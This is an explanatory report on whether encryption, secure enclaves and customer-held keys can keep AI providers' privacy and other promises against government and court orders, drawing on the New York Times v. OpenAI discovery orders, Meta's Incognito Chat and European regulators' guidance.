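# Can cryptographic and hardware designs make AI providers' promises survive government orders?

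## What AI providers promise and how a government can make them break it

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run large AI models on computers they own or rent, and sell access to the models over the internet. A user's question or instruction, called a prompt, goes to the company's servers, where the model computes an answer that is sent back to the user. Encryption normally protects the text in transit, but the model works on plaintext (data in readable, unencrypted form), so the prompt is readable on a machine the company controls while the model answers it. People type in their symptoms, debts, contracts and source code, so providers make promises about how they will treat that text and about the model that processes it.

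A government can make a provider break such a promise through a legal order or through official pressure that stops short of one. Both are called compulsion. A provider can challenge an order in court, but it may lose. Cryptographers and chip designers offer a different defence called technical inability, which means designing the service so that the provider cannot do what an order requires. Proposed designs include encryption keys that stay with the customer, processors that shut out their owners, and schemes that split the work among several parties. How much each design helps depends a good deal on the promise and the order.

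### Four kinds of promise

The promise most users have in mind is confidentiality, which means the provider will not read, keep or disclose what they type, or will do so only within stated limits. When a user deletes a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI promises to erase it from its systems within 30 days unless it has legal or security reasons to keep it, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). OpenAI's policy on government requests (2026) limits disclosure to valid legal process and to emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. Strictly speaking, then, a company that obeys a court has not broken its promise, because the promise included an exception. Few users read as far as that exception, and those who do worry about the legal orders it covers.

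Integrity is the promise to run the model and software that the company announced, without secret changes. This is very hard to check from outside, because a user sees only the answers. Those don't reveal whether the company has added a step that copies one account's prompts to a file, or has given the model different hidden instructions for that account. Confidentiality depends on integrity, since a service that keeps no prompts could start keeping them if somebody changed the code.

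Some companies also promise to refuse certain uses of their models, whoever the customer is. In 2026, Anthropic had a dispute with the Pentagon because it wanted to keep its Claude models out of autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans.

The last promise is continuity, meaning that the provider won't cut customers off. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for broad use and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Three days later, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's briefing *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026), the company announced that the US government had issued an export-control directive. Anthropic had to suspend access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. It could only be sure of complying by switching both models off for everyone, which it did while disputing the government's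 grounds. (A later version, Fable 5.2, is now publicly available.) Later that month OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners after the government asked it to, according to Bernama's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model After US Government Request* (2026). OpenAI describes this as a request, so the definition of compulsion has to include pressure as well as orders.

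### What an order can require

A government may want a provider to do more than hand over data, and a design that defeats one kind of order can be useless against another.

| Order | What the provider must do | Promise it breaks | Typical instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce | Hand over records it already holds | Confidentiality | Subpoena, warrant, discovery order in a lawsuit |
| Preserve | Keep records it would have deleted | Confidentiality | Preservation letter, court order |
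| Capture | Start recording what a user types from now on | Confidentiality | Wiretap order, FISA section 702 directive |
| Surrender keys or machines | Give up the means of decrypting data, or the hardware itself | Confidentiality, sometimes integrity | Warrant, All Writs Act order |
| Sign altered software | Vouch for a changed program so that devices or users accept it as genuine | Integrity, and through it confidentiality | All Writs Act order, UK technical capability notice |
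| Withdraw | Switch a product off, or deny it to some customers | Continuity | Export-control directive |
| Keep silent | Tell nobody about any of the above | Whichever promise the hidden order breaks | Gag order, secrecy rules attached to other instruments |

Promises about use do not appear in the third column because governments have mostly put pressure on them in a different way, through contracts and threats to a supplier's business.

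The legal instruments themselves need only a line or two each.

- A subpoena is a written demand for records or testimony. A prosecutor, an agency or a litigant's lawyer can usually send one without asking a judge first.
- A search warrant needs a judge, who must find probable cause to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime, and it must describe what the government may search for.
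- A National Security Letter lets the FBI demand limited information about a user's identity without a judge, normally with a ban on telling anyone.
- The All Writs Act, in force since 1789, lets federal courts issue the further orders they need to make their own rulings effective. The FBI relied on it in 2016 when it tried to make Apple write software to unlock an iPhone.
- Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the US government compel American providers to turn over the communications of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the programme each year and does not rule on individual targets. The renewal that Congress passed in April 2024 widened the range of companies covered and ran for two years, so the power's footing since April 2026 depends on later legislation. Congress had extended it at every earlier deadline.
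- The CLOUD Act of 2018 obliges providers under US jurisdiction to produce data they control even if the servers are abroad. It also allows agreements under which a foreign government can send its orders straight to American companies. Britain signed the first.
- A UK technical capability notice, under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 as amended in 2024, requires a communications company to build or keep the ability to help with warrants, which can include removing encryption that the company itself applied. A minister issues the notice, a judicial commissioner must approve it, and the company may not reveal it without permission. Apple received one in 2025, according to press reports.

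In the United States, which of these the police need to get someone's chatbot conversations depends on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law written with email in mind. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Riana Pfefferkorn argues that prompts and answers both count as the contents of electronic communications, so the government must get a warrant. Courts have long treated search engine queries this way. The government's own conduct also supports her view. A federal agent's application for ChatGPT records cited the Act, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may simply have reused a template for email warrants, and the FBI used a warrant to obtain a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot. A warrant requirement makes the conversations harder to obtain but doesn't put them out of reach, and they lack the privilege that the same words would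 have in a lawyer's office, as Christakis (2026) points out in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*

Governments make few such requests, but the number is rising fast. OpenAI received 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024. In the second half of 2025 it received 224 requests for account details, 75 for the content of chats and 10 emergency requests. It disclosed content in 62 of the 75 cases, from 84 accounts. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620, 146 and 28 requests of these three types for the first half of 2026. These counts exclude national security demands, which US law lets companies publish only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported "0-249" for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic reported "0-99" for all of 2024, after a one-year delay that appears to be mandatory. Both ranges include zero, so readers cannot tell whether either company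 received any demands. If a provider is ordered to keep its compliance secret, users do not learn that it has broken its promise and so cannot leave in response.

### The New York Times case: "will not" and "cannot"

The fullest public record of a provider breaking a confidentiality promise under orders comes from a copyright suit. The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in late 2023, and other newspapers and authors joined. They claim that OpenAI trained its models on their work without permission and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces it. To prove the second claim, they wanted to see ChatGPT's responses to users. The plaintiffs are private parties, but a federal court forced OpenAI to comply, and a court can do the same for a prosecutor.

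In January 2025 Ona T. Wang, the magistrate judge overseeing evidence gathering, denied a request to make OpenAI preserve all its logs. But Wang asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete, and wanted to know "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not". OpenAI's lawyers cited its users' wishes and the many privacy laws that give people a right to have their data deleted.

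A provider that holds the data, or could get it, can give a court reasons for refusing an order, but the judge can reject them and punish further refusal as contempt. If the provider has no means of reading the data, the judge has no reasons for refusal to weigh. The court may still fine the company, or a legislature may outlaw the design, but neither can extract the data from it.

OpenAI did not want to keep the chats its users deleted, but a court made it do so. Wang's *Order* (2025), dated 13 May, required the company to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, from then on until further notice. It expressly covered deletions requested by users and deletions required by privacy laws. For more than four months, chats that people deleted in ChatGPT disappeared from their screens, but OpenAI kept copies in a separate store. OpenAI says only a small, audited legal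 and security team could access them.

The order did not affect some OpenAI products. Business customers who reach OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API) can sign up for what the company calls Zero Data Retention. On the endpoints this covers, OpenAI does not log prompts or answers, so it had no records to preserve. ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, was exempt only because the court clarified on 27 May that its order did not cover it. OpenAI's systems do store Enterprise chats for as long as the customer's administrators choose, so another judge could order OpenAI to preserve them.

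Even Zero Data Retention protects customers less than it appears to, because OpenAI's servers still handle each prompt as plaintext to answer it. The company would have no old records to preserve or produce, but an order to capture prompts would cover everything from that day on. American courts have come close to this in civil cases too. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a federal court in California ordered TorrentSpy, a search site for shared files that kept no visitor logs, to start keeping them, reasoning that data passing through a server's memory was already stored. Zero retention therefore leaves the provider unable to disclose past prompts, but only its policy stops it from recording future ones. The customer also has to take the company's word that logging is off, so zero retention depends on the promise of integrity as well.

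The duty to preserve, which at first covered everybody, ended by agreement. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, released OpenAI from it as of 26 September. OpenAI must still keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It must also keep preserving logs from accounts tied to nearly ninety web domains that the newspapers had picked out, wherever the requests come from.

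### Twenty million conversations, then 88 million more

The plaintiffs' demand to see conversations was handled separately and reached different data. They first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and settled for 20 million. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), the sample was drawn at random from December 2022 to November 2024 and left out the Enterprise, education, business and API products. The law firm Anderson Kill adds that the sample excluded temporary and deleted chats. The newspapers' lawyers therefore did not receive the conversations that users had tried to delete in 2025, though accounts of the case often conflate the two sets of data. In October 2025 OpenAI said it would not turn the deleted chats over to anyone "at this time".

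OpenAI had expected to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. On 14 October 2025 the newspapers asked for the whole sample, and the court agreed in an order entered on 10 November. OpenAI (2025) made two main arguments in its December objection. First, it argued that handing over the whole sample would invade users' privacy. It was removing names, contact details and identifying numbers, but a conversation about someone's finances or immigration status remains private without the name, and the users were not part of the lawsuit and had no opportunity to object. The court had earlier protected the Times's own chat logs from OpenAI on similar grounds. Second, OpenAI argued that it could hand over fewer conversations, and offered to find the relevant ones with search terms and text matching. By the newspapers' own estimate, only 0.001 to 0.006 per cent of ChatGPT conversations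 had any particular bearing on their works, which would be 200 to 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million.

The court rejected both arguments. Wang had already held that the whole sample was relevant, since conversations that did not copy the newspapers' work could support OpenAI's defence, and that producing it placed little burden on the company or its users. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the orders on 5 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). On 9 March, after the two sides had agreed how to remove identifying details, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two further "reservoirs" of 78 million and 10 million logs, all from before OpenAI installed a filter against reproducing protected text. The text of that order appears on ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright suits, and Bloomberg Law's *New York Times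 Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) confirms the figure of 88 million. With the original sample of 20 million, the orders cover 108 million conversations. Some accounts speak of a further 108 million, which counts the original sample twice.

By comparison, government requests in the second half of 2025 yielded the content of 84 accounts. The figures measure different things, since the lawyers in the copyright case receive chats without names and under a strict confidentiality order, while the police receive a known person's chats to use them. Still, the largest recorded breach of confidentiality at an AI company came from civil discovery, and none of the users was accused of anything. Ordinary litigants can also seek a user's data. OpenAI (2026) now has a page of instructions for lawyers who want to serve a civil subpoena for it, and says it will notify the user first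 where the law allows.

The case also shows that a provider's claim of inability can be weak and hard to check. OpenAI told the court that it compresses old conversations and moves them to offline storage, where only a little information, such as the date, remains searchable. To find every chat that mentions the Times, it would have to unpack and process billions of them. That would be expensive and inconvenient, but possible with enough money. The claim is also open to dispute. In July 2026 the newspapers asked the court to sanction OpenAI, and a lawyer for the Daily News accused it of misrepresenting for two years how well it could search its training data and logs, as ABC News reported in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). Whoever is right, a court has to rely on testimony to determine what OpenAI's systems can do. A design whose limits outsiders could verify would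 avoid that dispute.

### Searching for a person by prompt

Most orders to produce records start from a known account. In October 2025, *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data* (Brewster, 2025) reported the first known federal warrant to OpenAI for user data, which started from known prompts and sought the person who had typed them. Homeland Security investigators were trying to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material. While chatting with an undercover agent, the administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and shared specific prompts with some of the answers. The warrant sought names, addresses, payment data and the person's other conversations, and OpenAI apparently complied by providing a spreadsheet. Investigators have since arrested a suspect.

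Lawyers call this a reverse warrant because the government starts with an act and uses the warrant to find the person who did it. Pfefferkorn, in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, considers this one properly drawn. It sought a single user, against whom the government already had ample evidence, and the prompts and lengthy answers were distinctive enough to make a false match very unlikely. A warrant for everyone who had ever asked a chatbot about a particular street address, or about abortion pills, would sweep in people whom nobody suspects of anything. OpenAI's stated policy is that a request must unambiguously identify the accounts it concerns, but a company that can find one account from its prompts can presumably find many accounts the same way.

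Google's experience with geofence warrants suggests what may happen to AI providers. These warrants demand the identity of every phone near a crime scene at a given time. After Google complied with some, they grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored users' location history so that it could no longer answer them. The Supreme Court has since taken up the constitutionality of such warrants in *Chatrie*. Writing shortly before the argument, Pfefferkorn doubted that any outcome would settle the matter for AI companies.

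Google could move location history onto its users' phones and still run a map service, but whether an AI company could do the same with conversations depends on what it is prepared to give up. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026), which summarizes a discussion among companies, academics and civil society groups, notes that governments can obtain only what a provider has kept and can link to a user, and that AI agents with access to email, browsers and login credentials are adding to this data. Providers use stored conversations to improve accuracy, tailor answers to the user and investigate misuse. A chatbot company that wants to be unable to read conversations must do without them for all these purposes, and must also find a way to compute answers to questions it cannot see.

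## Four views on whether a provider can bind itself

On 13 May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, which lets people talk to its AI model in WhatsApp in chats that the company says it cannot read. The model runs in secure enclaves, parts of a processor built to keep out the machine's own operator. In *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026), the law professors Christakis and Swire consider it the biggest structural change to chatbot privacy in two years. Apple had announced a similar service in 2024, and in November 2026 OpenAI said it was testing one, according to Miller's *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026). People who broadly agree on how these services work still disagree about whether a provider can use them to make a promise that a government cannot force it to break, and whether it should be allowed to.

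### Build the service so that there is nothing to hand over

Apple's engineers argued in June 2024 that a provider should be technically unable to see users' data. They were introducing Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which handles requests too demanding for the user's own device. They argued that a rule against looking at users' data is not enough in ordinary cloud services. A company may promise not to log what users type, but outsiders cannot check, and the company often cannot ensure that it keeps the promise. A software update may add logging by accident. An administrator repairing a failed server may copy users' data, and criminals try to steal administrators' credentials to get this kind of access.

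Apple therefore required that nobody but the user could ever access the data, "not even Apple staff" handling an emergency. It left remote log-in tools off the servers and promised to publish the software that runs on them. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a system built on similar principles, which Incognito Chat now uses.

Neither company's engineers say much about governments. Meta's list of possible attackers includes insiders, suppliers and malicious users, but not courts or police. Their reasoning still applies to government orders, because an order can only make a company use access that it has. In 2025, a judge could make OpenAI keep user chats it wanted to delete, because it was able to keep them.

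Moxie Marlinspike created the messaging app Signal and designed the encryption protocol that also protects WhatsApp. Goodin (2026), in *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did*, reported that Marlinspike's AI chat service, Confer, openly aims to make conversations unreadable to its operator, hackers and law enforcement. In an interview published in November 2026, Marlinspike said that people confide in a chatbot as if it were a friend when they are really in "a huge group chat". He doesn't consider Claude and ChatGPT private services, though he thinks the big labs could build one.

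He also rejects the main reason AI companies give for reading conversations, which is to catch misuse. In *Marlinspike says AI safety builds 'a machinery of mass surveillance'*, Constantin (2026) reports that Marlinspike described companies scoring everything users do for "badness" and passing the worst to human reviewers. Marlinspike would rather train narrow models to watch general models for bad tendencies. If that worked, a lab could give up its access to conversations without giving up on safety. That is doubtful, because watching a model for bad tendencies does not reveal a user who is planning a crime with the help of a well-behaved model.

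### The trust moves to others, who can also be compelled

Daniel Kahn Gillmor, a technologist at the American Civil Liberties Union, replied to Meta in *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix* (2025). WhatsApp messages between two people are end-to-end encrypted, so only the devices of the people in the conversation hold the keys. Gillmor points out that this encryption exists so that users don't have to trust Meta, which faces hackers, commercial temptation, and political pressure and legal compulsion from every country it operates in. An AI feature on Meta's servers puts the plaintext back on hardware that Meta owns, with a chip meant to keep Meta from reading it. Gillmor doesn't expect the chip to withstand a well-resourced attacker with access to the hardware, and under compulsion Meta would be that attacker.

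Gillmor then considers the other parties the design relies on. Before a phone sends anything, it checks a signed statement from the server's hardware about the software the server is running, a process called remote attestation. The signatures depend on the chip makers, AMD and Nvidia. Anyone who coerced or tricked either company into giving up its signing keys could make an impostor machine look genuine. Independent experts also need to examine the published software, and Gillmor asks who will pay them, particularly as Meta offered only compiled programs and some of the source code.

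*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, on Schneier on Security, explains that an enclave separates the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it. Marlinspike and the engineers count that separation as a protection, while Gillmor sees it as adding people who can be pressured. Meta's design also needs an outside company, Fastly, to relay requests so that Meta doesn't learn who sent them. Meta, Fastly and the chipmakers AMD and Nvidia are all American, so one government has jurisdiction over all four.

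The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has taken a similar position. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) contrast enclaves (TEEs) with the mathematical guarantees that end-to-end encryption helps to provide. They are less concerned about AI features that run entirely on the user's phone. On his own blog, where he writes as dkg, Gillmor similarly says that a messaging app with AI should run the model on the user's own hardware, and that confidential cloud computing rests on "shaky foundations".

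Meta has conceded a good part of this. Its engineers wrote that researchers have repeatedly got past the guarantees of enclaves, and that Meta had therefore added more layers of defence. The remaining dispute is largely about what to compare enclaves with. Gillmor and the EFF start from an encrypted message between two friends, and any AI feature on a company's servers is a step down from that. Marlinspike starts from ChatGPT, where the company receives every word. A person gains protection by moving sensitive questions from an ordinary chatbot to an enclave, but loses some by letting an AI model summarise a previously encrypted group chat.

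### No company should put itself beyond a lawful order

Police forces, child-safety bodies and many governments think providers should not make themselves technically unable to comply with warrants, however well the designs work. They argue that a judge who issues a warrant has weighed the evidence against the suspect's privacy, under rules that an elected legislature wrote, and decided that the police may look. In their view, a company that designs its service so that no warrant can succeed overrules judges in advance in every case, including those in which almost everyone would side with the police.

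In October 2020 the governments of the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, India and Japan issued a joint statement on end-to-end encryption. They said they supported strong encryption but asked companies to give police access to readable content, subject to lawful authority and proper oversight. European police chiefs went further in a joint declaration that Europol published in April 2024. They wanted companies to remain able to supply a suspect's data when lawfully asked and to detect illegal activity on their own platforms. They argued that societies had never before tolerated places that the police could not reach. Britain's National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children has campaigned for years for companies to keep the ability to detect illegal activity, because a company that cannot see messages cannot report images of abuse in them.

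These statements concern messages between people. Christakis and Swire, who don't share the police position, expect police to extend it to chatbots and to cite recent violence. One likely example is the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, after which OpenAI faced criticism for not alerting the police to the attacker's conversations. A provider that cannot read its chats cannot alert the police to them. The argument is in one respect stronger for chatbots than for messaging, because WhatsApp can say that it only carries other people's words, while Meta's own product writes one side of a conversation with Meta AI. Christakis and Swire call this an accountability gap, because the provider originates content that it cannot inspect.

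They also describe a self-interested reason for a company to want to be unable to read conversations. Several families have sued chatbot companies over deaths, and their cases depend on what the company knew or should have known. A company that cannot read conversations has no records showing that it knew. Plaintiffs could still argue that it should have designed the product better.

Defenders of enclaves point out that Meta can run its safety filters inside the enclave, where they can refuse a dangerous request or direct a suicidal user to help without revealing anything to Meta. This prevents some harmful answers, but it doesn't help a detective find out who asked the question.

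### Harder and easier to notice, with law beside it

Christakis and Swire take a middle position. They describe the protection in Incognito Chat as "architectural rather than absolute" because it depends on the enclave, the code inside it, the chip makers and the relay. Two people exchanging encrypted messages don't have to rely on any of these. But they think Incognito Chat is a real improvement over an ordinary chatbot, and they compare it with the temporary chats that several companies offer. OpenAI receives a temporary chat as plaintext and can keep it for up to thirty days, during which the company can be ordered to produce it. Incognito Chat keeps no text, so Meta "cannot be compelled to produce what does not exist on its servers".

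For an order to change the system so that it starts recording, the best evidence for a middle position is in the companies' own requirements, which are more modest than their slogans. Apple's engineers accept that someone might break into some of the servers, but they want targeting one chosen user to require a broad attack that is "likely to be detected", a property called non-targetability. Meta's engineers say that any attempt to alter the system's guarantees must either stop it from working or "become publicly discoverable". In these passages, the companies promise only that a breach would be difficult and conspicuous, not that it is impossible.

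This may be enough to matter when a government compels a provider. A gag order does little if carrying out the main order leaves a public trace, and a government that wants one person's chats may hesitate to compromise a service that millions use. Both points assume that someone outside is checking and that the government minds being caught.

Christakis argues that users need both architecture and policy, and by policy he means laws and contracts as well as the choices that product and security teams make. In March 2026, in the first part of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, he proposed a "Sealed Mode", in which the provider would limit its own access to a conversation by design from the moment of collection. In the second part, published in June, he wrote that a conversation the provider cannot read "cannot easily" be compelled or discovered, which leaves open the possibility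 that it sometimes could be.

Meta's conduct shows why technical design needs legal support. On 8 May 2026, five days before it announced Incognito Chat, the company removed optional end-to-end encryption from Instagram's direct messages. Meta said few people had used it, while some outside commentators suspected pressure from police and child-safety groups. A company that cannot read its users' conversations now can still withdraw the feature that prevents it and read later ones. The design does nothing to stop a government from demanding that withdrawal, though a law could.

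Christakis and Swire respond to the police case by noting that investigators already have location records, device metadata, facial recognition and a great deal of ordinary cloud data, so they would still have other sources of information if one kind of chat were unreadable. They ask whether the benefit to investigations justifies keeping everyone's conversations readable when hardly any of them interest the police, and they don't claim that the answer is obvious.

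### Where the four views part

Six questions separate these positions, and evidence can settle some of them better than others.

1. Must the provider see plaintext? Apple's engineers say that a large model in the cloud needs unencrypted access to the request, so end-to-end encryption in the usual sense won't work. Gillmor would keep the model on the user's device and avoid the problem. If neither the device nor a customer-held key can do the job, the choice is between an enclave and trusting the company.

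2. Does the hardware hold against whoever owns the building? Gillmor says that physical access generally defeats it. Apple accepts that an attacker might subvert some machines and relies on being able to stop them from choosing the victim. The record of published attacks, with what each one obtained and cost, matters more here than anybody's principles.

3. Can an order change the software or the signatures? Meta and Apple expect public logs to expose an altered version. The logs cannot help if a court makes the company publish the altered version as an ordinary update and nobody spots the difference, or if a chip maker gives up its keys.

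4. Does splitting trust among several parties help? It raises the number of companies that a government has to compel. How much that is worth depends on whether they are in different countries, and on whether they would notice or resist.

5. Will the state accept inability as an answer? A legislature can ban the design, and officials can press a company to drop it. On this question the police and Marlinspike disagree about what governments ought to do, so better engineering won't bring them together.

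6. Does any of this reach promises about use? All four views are mainly about confidentiality, and an enclave that hides prompts from the provider also hides misuse. The same hardware might instead enforce limits on what a customer does with a model. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, thinks enclaves could restrict and monitor AI systems while preserving users' privacy, but is unsure whether the security assumptions are acceptable. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the customer that wanted the limits removed was the government itself.

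## Customer-held keys and the moment the provider needs to read

For years, cloud companies have let business customers control the encryption keys to their stored records, and some AI companies now do the same. A provider without the key can hand over only encrypted data. This requires no special processors, only ordinary cryptography that has withstood decades of attack. The protection depends on who can use the key, and it is limited because a chatbot has to read a question before it can answer.

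### Envelope encryption

Large services usually encrypt with two layers of keys, a method called envelope encryption. A data key encrypts the record, and a master key encrypts the data key. OpenAI sells business customers a version called Enterprise Key Management (EKM), which its *EKM Technical FAQ* describes as follows.

1. OpenAI generates a data key and encrypts the customer's chats with it.
2. OpenAI sends the data key to the customer's key manager, a service that holds the master key and uses it on request. The key manager encrypts the data key and sends it back.
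3. OpenAI stores the encrypted data key next to the encrypted chats. It keeps the plain data key in memory for a while but never writes it to storage.
4. To open a chat later, OpenAI sends the encrypted data key to the key manager. If the customer's rules allow the request, the key manager decrypts the data key, and OpenAI decrypts the chat with it.

The two layers save time because the key manager handles only one short key, not the archive. They also let the customer cut off access by revoking the master key, since without it nobody can recover the data keys it encrypted or the chats encrypted with them. OpenAI says revocation normally takes effect within an hour, when the data keys in memory expire. After that the data is "shredded", and the customer cannot get it back either.

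A government that serves an order on the provider needs step 4 to succeed. The provider only has to be able to get the key manager to approve its request, so the government doesn't need the master key.

### Where the master key is kept

Many customers create the master key in the cloud company's own key service. The customer writes the rules for using the key and can delete it, so the industry calls it a customer-managed key. The term overstates the customer's control, because the cloud company runs the hardware that holds the key and the software that checks the rules. The company therefore has the technical means to decrypt the data. Its policies and contracts restrain it from doing so, but under an order it could produce readable records.

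A customer can instead keep the master key with another company or on its own premises, so that the cloud company must ask each time it needs to use the key. Google does this by combining an external key manager with Key Access Justifications, a feature that attaches a reason code to each request. The customer can approve or refuse requests by code, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications*, and with some partners the external key manager alone enforces the rules. One code covers access to answer a legal demand, so a customer can refuse every such request automatically. Google could then hand over encrypted records, plus anything it had already decrypted for work in progress.

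When it announced the feature, Google Cloud said it would make customers "the ultimate arbiters of access to their data". But Google supplies the reason code, and the customer has no independent way to check that a request marked as routine is routine. Thales, a French defence and security company, sells a key manager that works with Google's cloud, and its default policy allows all clients and all reasons, according to Thales' *Managing Google EKM Endpoint Policies*. A customer who never edits that policy may not realise that the key manager approves every request. Google Cloud's *View and act on justifications* warns that denials can make a service unavailable or limit the support Google can give. As of September 2025, Google Cloud offered justifications only with certain regional, regulatory and "sovereign" packages, and enforcement outside Google only with some of the sovereign ones.

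OpenAI's EKM falls between these two arrangements. It covers ChatGPT Enterprise and the API, and OpenAI says the master key always stays outside its systems. The key manager belongs to Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Oracle, and the customer can connect it to a key stored elsewhere. An order to OpenAI alone would therefore not produce the master key. But the service only works if the customer gives OpenAI standing permission to decrypt, and OpenAI could comply with an order using the same permission it uses to show people their old chats. The customer's log would record the requests, but it might not reveal that they came from a compelled search. OpenAI tells customers not to expect requests to match messages, because it reuses keys held in memory and has to fetch more when somebody returns to an old conversation. A compelled search of one employee's chats could therefore look like that employee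 reopening old conversations.

In the last arrangement, the user's own phone or laptop creates and keeps the key, and encrypts everything before uploading it. The provider has no key manager from which to request the key. Under an order, it could produce the encrypted text and whatever it knows about the account, such as a name, payment details and times of use. This arrangement is less convenient for users, who lose their chats if they lose both the device and any recovery code.

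Encryption on the device also stops protecting a text once the user shares it with an AI service. Fortune (2026) reported in August on a ChatGPT plugin that can read Apple Messages, which are end-to-end encrypted. Proton, which sells encrypted email, warned that the plugin also affects people who never use ChatGPT, because somebody they write to may install it. OpenAI says the messages stay on the computer by default, but some leave it when the user asks a question that requires sending them to the model.

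### One chat, stored and live

Suppose a lawyer asks a company chatbot at ten in the morning whether a client's secret takeover plan could run into competition law. The question travels encrypted, and the provider's server decrypts it on arrival. The model turns the words into long lists of numbers and puts them through billions of multiplications, in which every word can affect the answer. Good encryption makes text look random, so an ordinary model would find nothing in it to work on. (Methods of computing directly on encrypted data do exist, but they are slow.)

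A minute later the provider encrypts the question and answer and stores them. The customer's key begins to matter only at this point. At three in the afternoon the lawyer asks a follow-up. The model doesn't retain the morning's exchange, so the provider decrypts it and feeds it back in with the new question. A stored chat becomes readable on the provider's machines again each time somebody continues it.

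The provider could hand over different things at each point:

| Moment | Master key in the provider's cloud | Master key outside, approving each use | Key on the user's device |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is answering | Readable text | Readable text | Readable text, unless the model runs on the device |
| The chat is in storage and the service is working normally | Readable text | Readable text if the key manager approves, or if the data key is still in memory | Encrypted text |
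| The chat is in storage and the customer has withdrawn the key | Encrypted text, if the company has disabled the key as promised | Encrypted text, once keys in memory expire | Encrypted text |

The top row of the table is almost the same in every column. A customer-held key may defeat an order to produce last month's chats, but a provider ordered to start recording today doesn't need the key, because it can copy the text before encrypting it. OpenAI's Zero Data Retention has the same gap. Against an order for old records, it protects the customer better than a customer-held key does, since there is nothing to decrypt, but the customer gives up its chat history. The main attempt to protect the live prompt is confidential inference, which runs the model in secure enclaves.

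### What European regulators accepted

European privacy regulators considered the same difference between storing and processing data before chatbots became popular. In July 2020, in *Schrems II*, the EU's highest court ruled that European organisations sending personal data abroad must check whether foreign surveillance law undermines the contracts protecting it. If it does, they must add safeguards or stop sending the data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, then worked through a series of scenarios in its Recommendations 01/2020, updated in June 2021.

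In that version, the EDPB (2021) assumed that contracts cannot bind a foreign government and asked what technology could do. It also noted that an American company's duties under FISA section 702 "may extend to any cryptographic keys" needed to read the data.

Use case 1 covers storage, such as backups, where the foreign company never needs to read the data. The Board found encryption effective here under certain conditions. The exporter must encrypt the data before sending it and verify who is receiving it. The encryption must be strong enough to resist the authorities in the company's country for as long as the data needs to stay secret. The software must implement the encryption correctly, and the exporter must manage the keys reliably. Only the exporter, or a body it trusts in the European Economic Area or a country with equivalent protection, may control the keys.

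A customer-managed key in an American company's cloud fails the last condition. OpenAI's EKM could perhaps meet that condition if the customer kept the master key in Europe, but it would still fail the first because OpenAI receives the chats in readable form and encrypts them itself. Encryption on the user's device could meet all six conditions for storage.

Use case 5 covers data that the exporter splits among independent processors in different jurisdictions, so that none can reconstruct it alone. The Board accepted this too, provided the method stays secure even if a processor cheats and there is no evidence that the authorities in those jurisdictions work together to reassemble the data. Two American companies would not qualify, and two companies in countries that share intelligence might not either.

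Use case 6 covers cloud services that need readable data to work, as an ordinary chatbot does. For these services, the Board was "incapable of envisioning an effective technical measure" against excessive government access. It added that encrypting data both in transit and in storage is not enough if the foreign company holds the keys.

The finding now has less legal force than it may seem to, because it applies only where the foreign government's powers go too far in practice. In July 2023 the European Commission decided that American law adequately protects data sent to companies that join a certification scheme, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court rejected a challenge to that decision by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament. Use case 6 therefore doesn't by itself forbid a European firm to use an American chatbot. Its technical judgement still applies to any service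 that reads prompts on ordinary servers. The Board based that judgement on the technology of the time and left room for later methods that don't require readable access. Whether enclaves count is debatable, since the chip still works on plaintext even if its operator cannot see it.

### OpenAI's plan for encryption on the device

OpenAI has said it wants to go further than EKM, and to do so for ordinary users. In August 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company was "very serious" about adding encryption to ChatGPT, probably starting with temporary chats, but had no timeline, according to Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025). Three months later, while the newspapers were demanding 20 million conversations, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote in the company's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) that its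 long-term plan included "client-side encryption for your messages with ChatGPT", meaning encryption on the user's device. He said OpenAI believed this would help keep conversations inaccessible to everyone else, "even OpenAI".

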